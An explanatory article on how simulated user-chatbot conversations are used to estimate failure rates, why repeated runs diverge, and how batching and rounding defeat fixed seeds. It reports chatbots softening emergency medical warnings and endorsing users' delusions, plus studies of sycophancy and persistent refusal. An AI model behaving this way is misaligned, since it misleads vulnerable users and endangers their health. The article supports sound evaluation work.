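# Why repeated simulated conversations diverge, and how many runs a failure rate needs

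## What is a simulated conversation, and what does its failure rate measure?

A simulated conversation is a dialogue between two language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. One model plays a human user, and the other is the chatbot under test, which responds as it would to a customer. Developers and researchers generate hundreds or thousands of these dialogues to look for behaviour that a single question and answer would not reveal, such as a chatbot giving in under pressure or strengthening a user's false belief. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same set-up can produce a harmless conversation in one run and an alarming one in the next. Testers therefore want to know the failure rate, which is the share of many such conversations in which the bad behaviour occurs.

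A test with only one question can miss failures that appear later in a conversation. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) examined three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use through WhatsApp. The chatbots recognised medical emergencies early in the conversations, but softened their warnings when the simulated patients played down their symptoms without adding any new medical facts. One chatbot, which would have passed a test of its first answer, later agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" because the user thought that babies sleep a lot.

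### The three parts

In a simulated conversation, a language model called the simulated user writes the user's messages to the target model, whose behaviour is being tested. The judge, which can be a model or a person, decides whether the conversation contains the failure. The scenario stays fixed from one conversation to the next and consists of the user's persona and aim, the opening, the system prompts (standing instructions that each model receives before the conversation starts) and the length limit. Mittal and colleagues use "scenario" more narrowly, to mean the user's immediate situation, and treat the persona separately. A run is one complete conversation generated from a scenario, and a turn is one user message together with the target model's reply. Other tools also use multi-turn simulated conversations, including SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots on simulated vulnerable users.

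This example and its numbers are fictitious. A developer worries that its chatbot will endorse a user's growing false belief that they have made a scientific discovery. It writes 40 scenarios, each with a different person and discovery. In one, a retired surveyor has noticed a pattern in the prime numbers and comes to believe, over a long evening, that it explains gravity. Before the first run, the developer defines a failure as a conversation in which, at some turn, the target model tells the user, as its own assessment, that the discovery is real, or advises the user to act as if it were. The developer then runs each scenario 5 times, with up to 50 turns per run, which produces 200 conversations. The judge finds failures in 4 of them, or 2%.

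The failure is plausible. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes chatbots that often reframe a user's delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss the counterevidence. The invented test also resembles real ones, such as Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech built. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which Kimi-K2, an openly available model, plays a trusting and easily influenced "seeker".

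### One turn of the loop

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, write the procedure out exactly. Call the conversation after *t* − 1 turns the history, H(*t* − 1). At the start it is empty. Turn *t* then goes as follows, where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from":

1. The simulated user writes a message from the scenario and the history: *u*(*t*) ~ U( · | scenario, H(*t* − 1)).
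2. The target model writes a reply from the history and that message: *v*(*t*) ~ A( · | H(*t* − 1), *u*(*t*)).
3. The software appends the pair to the history, which becomes H(*t*), and the next turn begins.

The two models receive different information. In ImpactBench, the simulated user has a persona, a stated goal and a hidden adversarial goal, and it writes a short private plan before each message. The software removes the plan, makes the spelling and punctuation slightly worse, and delivers the message. The target model receives only the exchanged messages and, if the scenario supplies one, a system prompt.

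In the surveyor's conversation, each reply becomes part of the input to every later step. At turn 12, the history holds eleven exchanges. The simulated user works from these and its instructions, and writes that a friend has checked the table of primes and found no mistake. The target model replies that the pattern is striking. At turn 13, both models work from a history that includes this remark, and the surveyor's next message may well rely on it. If the target model had instead asked what measurement could prove the idea wrong, turn 13 would have started from a different history, and the surveyor would have had to deal with the question.

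The loop ends when the simulated user signals to stop or the conversation reaches its limit, which is six turns in ImpactBench. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues then give the judge the finished conversation and a written rubric, but withhold the scenario and the simulated user's instructions so that the verdict is based on what the two parties wrote. The judge returns a yes or no with a justification of up to three sentences. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), another benchmark with separate models for user, target and judge, the judge instead scores every turn. The rates a tester can compute later depend on whether the judge scores individual turns or whole conversations.

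### Tokens, sampling and temperature

The random draws in steps 1 and 2 happen once per token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models, and Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* equates 100 tokens with roughly 60 to 80 words. For each next token, the model computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidates to continue the phrase "So long and thanks for": "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. In a step called sampling, the software picks one candidate at random according to these probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and has the model compute new probabilities for the next one. If messages run to about 150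 words, a conversation of 50 turns takes roughly 20,000 draws, about half of them for the simulated user.

Temperature is the setting that loads the die. The model first gives each candidate *i* a score *x*(*i*), and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

P(*i*) = exp(*x*(*i*)/τ) / Σ exp(*x*(*j*)/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. Lowering τ stretches the gaps between the scores, so that the favourite gains at the expense of the rest. In the textbook's example "all" goes from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. In the limit the model always writes the likeliest token, which practitioners call greedy decoding and, as Jurafsky and Martin remark, mostly avoid, because the text comes out generic and repetitive.

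Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. Randomness is part of how such a target model behaves in normal use, so a failure rate has to include it.

### What the rate is a rate of

The failure rate of a scenario *s*, written *p*(*s*), is the probability that a run generated from *s* contains at least one failure within the turn limit. The probability is taken over all the random draws in the run, both the simulated user's and the target model's. *p*(*s*) therefore describes the target model paired with a particular simulated user, not the target model alone. For example, a surveyor who asks for criticism and one who seeks praise will get different rates from the same chatbot. The rate also depends on the turn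 limit, and a longer limit can raise it but can't lower it.

The persona can have a large effect. *AI induced psychosis* (2025), a blog post by Tim Hua, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench and quite well with personas that Hua wrote. Hua interprets this to mean that the model is susceptible to the Spiral-Bench type of persona but not to his. The two tests also differ in grading, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it is reason enough to name the personas when quoting a failure rate.

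The natural summary for a set of *K* scenarios is the average failure rate, (*p*(1) + … + *p*(*K*))/*K*. When every scenario gets the same number of runs, the share of all runs that fail estimates this average. The developer's 2% is such an estimate. We can now distinguish three questions that sound alike.

How often a given persona fails is a single *p*(*s*), which the average over scenarios doesn't show. The average is 2% whether all 4 failures came from the surveyor or four scenarios failed once each. In the first case, the surveyor's scenario failed in 4 of 5 runs and the other 39 scenarios in none of 195, so the developer has one serious weakness to repair. In the second, four personas each failed in 1 of 5 runs, and the problem looks diffuse. These per-persona rates are rough, because five runs can only give 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

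The question "How often does the model fail across such personas?" is about an average, usually over more than the 40 scenarios at hand. The developer wants to know about people who believe that they have discovered something, and the 40 scenarios are a sample of them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance in results on ordinary test questions. "Prediction noise" comes from a model's different answers to the same question, and "data noise" comes from the choice of these questions over other, equally good ones. Only someone who cares about one specific set of questions may ignore data noise. The same is true of scenarios. ImpactBench runs each of its 4,854 scenarios once with each of ten target models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. This is a sensible way to estimate an average, but it gives only a single yes or no for any one scenario with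 any one model.

A per-turn failure rate divides by the number of turns instead of the number of runs. If all 200 runs went to the full 50 turns, the developer has 10,000 turns. With one endorsing reply in each of the 4 failed runs, the share of bad turns is 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%. This makes the chatbot look fifty times safer than the 2% does, on the same evidence. The per-turn rate also depends on how many bad replies each failed run contains. If the target model endorses the discovery for ten turns in each failed run, the share of bad turns rises to 0.4%, while the share of failed runs stays at 2%. How risk builds up over a conversation depends on a third quantity, the per-turn hazard, which is the probability that the *first* failure comes at a given turn if none came before. Some real tests use turns as their unit. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of ChatGPT with Kimi-K2 as the simulated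 user, two human graders and a model rated each of 1,120 turns from only 56 conversations.

All three quantities also depend on the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong or inconsistent. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had their judge model assess the same 240 conversations three times, the three verdicts agreed in 82.5% of cases, and in 90% of cases where the rubric described a harmful behaviour. That is a lot of inconsistency when the failure rate is 2%. The developer can read the 4 flagged conversations, but failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the other 196.

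### Simulated users and real ones

The failure rate applies to conversations with simulated users. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists six earlier tests of how chatbots reinforce delusions and notes that none is based on real conversations between users and chatbots. How much this matters is not yet known, but studies have found some differences between simulated and real people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models imitate 391 British participants who had revised their opinions after reading Reddit comments. The models changed their stance more often than the people did, and by smaller steps. A simulated surveyor may therefore drift into his belief more smoothly than a real one.

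The simulated surveyor may also continue the conversation for too long. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models prompted to play users are poor at ending conversations. If a real surveyor would close the window at turn 8 but the simulated one continues to turn 50, the failure has 42 more chances to occur. A 2% failure rate therefore describes how two models behaved on 40 scripts, and doesn't predict that 2% of real customers with a pet theory will be told they are right.

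### What one transcript is worth

Suppose the developer publishes one of its four bad conversations, in which the chatbot urges the surveyor to write to a physics journal. If the judge was right about it, the transcript shows that the target model can do this in this scenario, with these settings. It shows almost nothing about how often the model does it, because the transcript comes without the number of runs behind it. The same transcript could come from a chatbot that fails in half of all runs or from one that fails once in a thousand. The first has a 75% chance of producing at least one such conversation in two runs, and the second has an 86% chance in 2,000 runs.

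A published failure is only slightly better evidence of the failure rate if the developer made a single run and decided in advance to publish it whatever it contained. The exact 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies) then extends from 2.5% to 100%. Searching for bad examples is still worth doing, but it is a separate task from counting them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend one tool, Petri, for discovering a behaviour and their own, Bloom, for measuring how often it appears. A reassuring transcript is weak evidence for the same reason as an alarming one. At a failure rate of 2%, 49 out of 50 runs contain no failure, so a developer who reads one conversation will most likely see none.

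## Why do repeated runs of the same conversation diverge?

Two runs of the same scenario start from identical text, but what follows rarely matches beyond the first few words. Random sampling picks a different token in one run, the other speaker responds to the changed message, and part of the change carries over into later turns. How often the outcome also differs, with one run failing and the other not, depends on the scenario.

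### The first differing token

Suppose that two runs have the same history so far and that each picks its next token at random, independently of the other. If candidate *i* has probability P(*i*), both runs pick it with probability P(*i*)². The chance that they pick the same token is the sum over all candidates:

agreement = Σ P(*i*)²

For the textbook's four candidates after "So long and thanks for", this comes to 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about 0.33. Most tokens are easier to predict, because grammar and spelling leave little choice in the middle of a phrase. With only two candidates, the more likely one needs a probability of about 97.4% to give an agreement of 0.95.

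Even with a 0.95 probability of agreeing on each token, two runs soon diverge. The probability that they are still identical after *n* tokens is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% after 100 tokens. Half of all pairs differ by the 14th token, and only about one pair in 28,000 stays identical through a 150-word message of some 200 tokens. For two runs of a 50-turn conversation, each roughly 20,000 tokens long, to have an even chance of matching throughout, they would have to agree with probability 0.999965 at every token.

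Agreement in real text varies from token to token, so a constant 0.95 is a simplification, and some measurements suggest it is too high. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents, which are language models that repair software by issuing commands and reading the results. The median position at which two runs of the same task first differed was token 5 for one model at temperature 1.0 and token 9 for another at 0.6. Constant agreement of about 0.87 and 0.93, respectively, would produce those medians. At temperature 0 the medians rose to tokens 56 and 32, but the runs still diverged because the computation itself varies slightly from run to run.

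The formula no longer applies after the split, because the model now computes each run's probabilities from a different text. The runs may well produce the same phrase again later, but the earlier difference stays in the history and can influence every token that follows. Many first differences are harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but a few change the direction of the text.

### Two speakers who react to each other

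When a model answers a single question, runs can differ only within that one reply, and the question keeps the reply on topic. In a simulated conversation, the other speaker reacts to the reply, so a difference in one turn can change the turns that follow. If the target model asks the retired surveyor how many primes he has checked, the conversation may turn to statistics. If it asks what made him think of gravity, he may tell a story about measuring hills, and the model may compliment his intuition.

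Runs would diverge even if the target model always gave the same reply to the same history, because the simulated user's messages would still vary and the model's replies would vary with them. Feedback between the speakers can also make runs converge. For example, a simulated user playing a surveyor who is told to keep asking whether he should write to a journal will reach that question from many different starting points. Having two speakers creates more ways for the wording to differ, but how far the substance drifts depends on how tightly the scenario constrains the simulated user.

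Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions into pieces, drawing on existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. For example, one arithmetic problem becomes a question about how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, followed by separate facts about how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how quickly they melt. In the single-turn condition, the model received the whole original instruction in one message. In the multi-turn condition, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that fitted best and rephrasing it. They tested 15 models at temperature 1, running each instruction 10 times in each condition, and produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

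Laban and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 100. For each instruction, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and *unreliability* as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, then averaged both over the instructions. From the single-turn to the multi-turn condition, mean performance fell by an average of 39%, aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%. In the multi-turn condition, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Splitting the instructions explains little of the loss, because models given all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their single-turn performance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, unreliability rose sharply as soon as the information was spread over two turns.

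In another experiment, Laban and colleagues varied the temperatures of both speakers. The table shows the unreliability at the highest and lowest settings they tried.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, target at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini, target at 0 | GPT-4o, target at 1.0 | GPT-4o, target at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Multi-turn, simulated user at 1.0 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
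| Multi-turn, simulated user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

In a single turn, setting the temperature to 0 lowers GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability is still 29.7, about ten times as high, even with both speakers at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues explain that a single reply has little room to deviate, whereas one different token in an early turn can cause further deviations in all the later ones. This fits the mechanism described above, although the experiment measured final scores and did not trace individual differences through the turns.

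The table is weaker evidence on how much each speaker contributes. With the target model at temperature 0, lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1.0 to 0 cuts GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5, but GPT-4o's only from 31.8 to 29.7. Lowering the temperature sometimes even increased unreliability. With the simulated user at 0.5, GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 31.7 to 40.5 as its own temperature fell from 1.0 to 0, so individual figures are probably noisy. The simulated user also had to deliver the same facts in every run, which leaves much less room for feedback than a surveyor who can say whatever suits his persona.

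### What a gap between percentiles can show

The unreliability measure runs from 0 to 100, but it is coarse on four of the six tasks. These tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. With ten runs and the usual linear interpolation, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 0 if all the runs agree, 10 if exactly one differs, and 100 otherwise. An instruction that fails in two runs out of ten therefore gets the same unreliability as one that fails in five. An average of 50 on these tasks means that roughly half of the instructions had clearly mixed results, not that the quality of a typical answer varies by half.

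The measure also changes with the average score. If a model solves an instruction in 90% of single-turn runs and 65% of multi-turn runs, and every run is independent, the expected gap over ten runs is about 30 for single-turn and 92 for multi-turn. Unreliability triples even though only the success rate differs. For a pass/fail result, the success rate determines how much the runs of one instruction vary, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) that peaks at *p* = 0.5.

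Aptitude has the opposite weakness. It stays at 100 as long as at least two of the ten runs succeed, even if successes fall from ten to two. The claim that models in conversation lose reliability much more than ability rests partly on this. Still, the small loss of aptitude indicates that multi-turn performance did not fall mainly because some instructions became impossible for the model, with ten failures out of ten, and that models usually still solved an instruction in some runs and failed it in others. The temperature result also still holds, because a model whose runs all ended alike would have an unreliability of 0 at any success rate.

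The age of the models limits the numbers more seriously. The newest of the 15, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The 112% increase applies to those models on analytical tasks with a correct answer, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for a current chatbot talking to a surveyor about gravity. But work from 2026 on other tasks confirms that repeated runs of newer models diverge early and sometimes end differently.

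### Why an early difference can last

A bad reply in one turn can affect later turns, as an experiment by Laban and colleagues shows. After the conversation had revealed all the pieces of an instruction, the simulated user restated them together in one last message and the target model tried again. GPT-4o reached 76.6% this way, compared with 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before it. The preceding conversation lowered its score even though a correct answer in an earlier turn would also have counted. Laban and colleagues found that models give full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and later rely too heavily on their own wrong attempts.

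In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same persistence in three behaviours: refusing a request, giving in to the user's opinion (sycophancy) and stating falsehoods (hallucination). They asked three openly available models series of questions from existing datasets and recorded whether each answer showed the behaviour (+) or not (−). From these sequences they estimated P(+|+), the probability that an answer shows the behaviour if the previous answer showed it, and P(−|−), the probability that an answer lacks the behaviour if the previous answer lacked it. If the previous answer made no difference, P(+|+) would equal the overall rate *p* and P(−|−) would equal 1 − *p*, so a sum above 1 means persistence.

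The average sum was 1.31. Refusal persisted most. On one dataset of harmful requests, the models refused with probability 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after an answer that wasn't a refusal. The closest of these behaviours to endorsing a false discovery is sycophancy towards a user who suggests a *wrong* answer, which had a probability of 0.25 after a sycophantic answer and 0.11 otherwise. These models ran at temperature 0, so the persistence can't be a by-product of the sampling settings.

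Part of this persistence may come from the questions, however. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent, and even a model with no memory is likely to refuse two similar requests for dangerous information. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. This could mean that persistence needs a coherent topic, as they conclude, or that the similarity of neighbouring questions had produced much of it. A better test, run on only one of the three models, kept the question fixed and compared the answers after different preceding states. The sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, so some persistence remained, but it was much smaller than the headline figure.

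We can also use these numbers to estimate how long the effect of a single event would last. Let λ be the sum minus 1. In a chain where only the previous answer counts, λ is how much the behaviour in one answer raises its probability in the next, and λ*ᵗ* is how much it raises that probability *t* answers later. For refusal, λ is 0.57, so one refusal raises the chance of another by 57 percentage points at the next question but by only 6 points at the fifth. For sycophancy towards a wrong suggestion, λ is 0.14, and the effect falls to 2 points by the second question. Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three questions back had some influence of their own, so the real decay is slower, though "lock-in" is still a strong word for the effect.

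The surveyor's conversation might show more persistence, because the simulated user reacts to the model's answers. Simhi and colleagues fixed their questions in advance, so a sycophantic answer could not make the next question more leading. A simulated surveyor who has just heard praise may reply more confidently and ask for more, which adds his enthusiasm to the conversation history alongside the target model's own praise. How much this increases persistence is an open question. Persistence affects the developer's failure rate only if it occurs before the first endorsement, for example when flattery at turn 5 makes an endorsement at turn 20 more likely.

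### Different words, same ending

Two runs can differ in every sentence and still receive the same verdict. If the surveyor's scenario has a failure rate of 2%, two independent runs both fail with probability 0.02² and both pass with probability 0.98². Their verdicts therefore match about 96% of the time, though their wording would practically never match. At a failure rate of 50%, the verdicts would match only half the time. The amount of difference between two transcripts therefore doesn't show how often the verdict would change.

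In Bjarnason and colleagues' study of coding agents, runs diverged in both their text and their outcomes. Three models attempted the same 500 software repairs ten times with each of two control programs at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. Automatic tests decided whether each repair worked. The text often diverged within the first few percent of a run's tokens, but the outcomes diverged less often. When each task was attempted five times, Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 succeeded every time on 49.1% of tasks and failed every time on 23.8%, so outcomes matched on about 73% of tasks and were mixed on 27%. With DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 and the other control program, outcomes were mixed on 37%.

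Overall scores hide most of this variation, because a lucky success on one task tends to offset an unlucky failure on another. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of ten passes through the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this spread, and in some configurations the spread was larger than at the recommended temperature. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from a single pass could therefore be luck. The agents ran commands on a computer and didn't talk to a simulated user, so the size of the spread doesn't carry over to chatbots.

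In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B started a repair task on the web framework Django with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other with a plan to check the source code in general. The first then searched a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a cascade from token 94, but a single pair can't prove that the split caused the different outcomes, because either plan might have succeeded in some continuations and failed in others. Testing this would take many new continuations from each side of the split.

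The meaning of a conversation can stay within a narrow range even as its vocabulary grows. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They did three runs for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They converted every ten rounds of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. The models kept introducing new words to the end, but the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close to each other. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

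At extreme temperatures, more randomness in the tokens can produce less variety in meaning between runs. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4's output grew about 36-fold, but the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. The text had broken into fragments that were similar from run to run.

The distance of 0.45 at temperature 0 arose without any random choice of tokens. Kong and colleagues attribute such differences to the names and identifiers that the software assigned to the speakers anew in each run. These entered the text, and the speakers used them to address one another, so the runs never had identical inputs. That explanation is plausible, although slight variation in the computation may also have contributed. A developer can check whether the testing software gives the surveyor a new name or inserts the current time in each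 run. If it does, five runs of "the same scenario" are runs of five slightly different scenarios.

Two runs can also be close in meaning and still end differently. Kong and colleagues studied idle talk among equals, with no user who wants something and no failure to count, and their measure responds mainly to what a conversation is about. Two runs of the surveyor's scenario would both cover primes, gravity and a letter to a journal, so their embeddings would probably be close together. Yet the target model might tell the surveyor that he is right in only one of them. Detecting that difference requires a judge with a definition of the failure.

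### How far the comparison with chaos goes

Small causes with large effects recall the mathematics of chaos, and Bjarnason and colleagues do speak of a butterfly effect. In a chaotic system, the rules leave nothing to chance, but two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different states. If the initial distance is δ(0), the distance after time *t* grows roughly as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ(0) · exp(λ*t*),

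where λ is now the Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of this sensitivity. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) set the temperature of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0 and added a tiny disturbance to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, both versions wrote the same tokens at first, and the internal difference sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the disturbance was just large enough to make a different token the most likely. The two texts then diverged quickly, and the distance between them levelled off.

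This pattern is why Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. The exponent describes the smooth growth of an arbitrarily small difference, but two different texts must differ by at least one whole token. The estimated exponent is negative while the tokens match, jumps to a positive value when one changes, and becomes meaningless once the distance levels off. An exponential curve fits such data poorly. Jaca and colleagues therefore propose counting the tokens until the first difference, which Bjarnason and colleagues also measured in coding agents.

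The comparison supports only the conclusion that a language model can respond strongly to a minute change even without random sampling, so nearly identical starting points may not produce similar texts. Ordinary runs at temperature 1 would diverge even if the model were perfectly insensitive to small changes, because each run gets new random draws at every token. Sensitivity in the wording also does not imply that the failure rate is unstable, because chaotic systems can have very stable averages. For example, July can be reliably warmer than January even where nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead.

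Jaca and colleagues used single prompts and no second speaker, but one part of their experiment bears on long conversations. They limited the model to a window of previous tokens. With windows of intermediate length, the texts often never diverged, because the model wrote enough identical tokens to fill the window before the disturbed prompt could change anything. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts did diverge, but later. A difference from turn 1 can therefore still change what a chatbot writes at turn 50, unless the software shortens the history that the chatbot receives.

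## Does fixing the random seed make runs repeatable?

A fixed seed makes a run repeatable only if the model also computes exactly the same probabilities each time, and on a shared server it usually doesn't. The numbers used to pick tokens come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a list of numbers that look random. The seed is its starting number, so the same seed always produces the same list.

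The textbook gives four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for". One simple way to sample is to lay them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with "all" covering 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, "your" 0.77 to 0.92 and "that" the rest. If the random number generator's next number is 0.60, the software writes "the". A fixed seed makes that number 0.60 in every run, but it doesn't fix the boundaries. If a small difference in the calculation moves the first boundary from 0.440 to 0.441, a draw of 0.4405 gives "the" in one run and "all" in the next.

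Even with a fixed seed, the random draws are repeatable only if the server handles them properly. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library behind many language models, isn't repeatable when a server processes several requests together. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, therefore has a replacement that computes each request's random numbers from that request's own seed.

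### Why the probabilities shift

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running language models, keeps only two or three significant digits and has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose true sum is 1.0043:

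- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1, because 0.0016 had already disappeared in the first addition.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same result, but with other numbers the last digit can still differ.

A model's score for a token is the result of many such additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, attributes unrepeatable output mainly to changes in the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. The software divides the sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. The surveyor's message can therefore get slightly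 different scores at noon and at midnight. The post also shows that a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU, gave exactly the same bits each time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, support this explanation with a control. They ran each text through a model twice by itself and once in a batch of 32. The most likely next token was always the same in the two individual runs and changed only in the batch.

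### From the last digit to a different word

A rounding error can change which token a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answering a question in BF16 gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware configuration, after the same preceding text, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature 0, the model therefore wrote "know" on the first configuration and "have" on the second.

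A rounding error could erase even a lead of almost six percentage points. The ratio of the two probabilities corresponds to a difference in score of ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125. Between 16 and 32, consecutive BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, the smallest change that the format can express was enough to remove the lead.

Most tokens are unlikely to change between runs because one candidate is much more probable than the others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times per setting on four types of chip and measured the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly varied. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two candidates, raising one candidate's score by 0.125 raises its probability from 50% to 53.1%,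 but from 99% only to 99.1%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the most likely token changed only where the top two scores were nearly tied. In one test with a small model in FP16, another 16-bit format, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. The original gap between the scores was below 0.05 in every case, and only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small. When they compared the formats directly, they counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

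Sampling above temperature 0 does not remove the problem. With a fixed seed, the token changes when the random draw falls between the old and new boundaries between two tokens' probability ranges. If, for illustration, the chance of this were 0.1% per token, two runs with the same seed would stay identical through a 200-token message about 82% of the time, but through the 20,000 tokens of a 50-turn conversation only about twice in a billion.

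### How often texts differ, and what it costs to stop them

Thinking Machines gave an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and generated 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect. The completions included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the completions shared their first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 completions were identical after the company replaced the relevant GPU programs (kernels) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

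The deterministic software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. At the improved version's speed, a developer could run only about 124 conversations in the machine time that 200 take with the normal software.

Hardware also affects repeatability. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out its working before answering), the text differed across configurations on more than 90% of the MATH500 mathematics problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

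The score varied much less than the text. The model's accuracy on MATH500 in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the 12 configurations. On AIME'24, a test set of only 30 math competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, because each problem counts for more than 3 points. In FP32, accuracy on AIME'24 did not vary.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged in their test.

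Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's batch-invariant mode and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. The loss can be greater when only one request needs repeatable output, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. When one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that numerical differences seldom change a token. It works as follows:

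1. The server generates a stretch of tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes the stretch in a block of fixed size, so that the order of additions is the same every time.
3. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If one differs, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

Only requests that require determinism go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request required determinism, the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Gond and colleagues measured this on one model with 8 billion parameters, so the savings on much larger models could differ.

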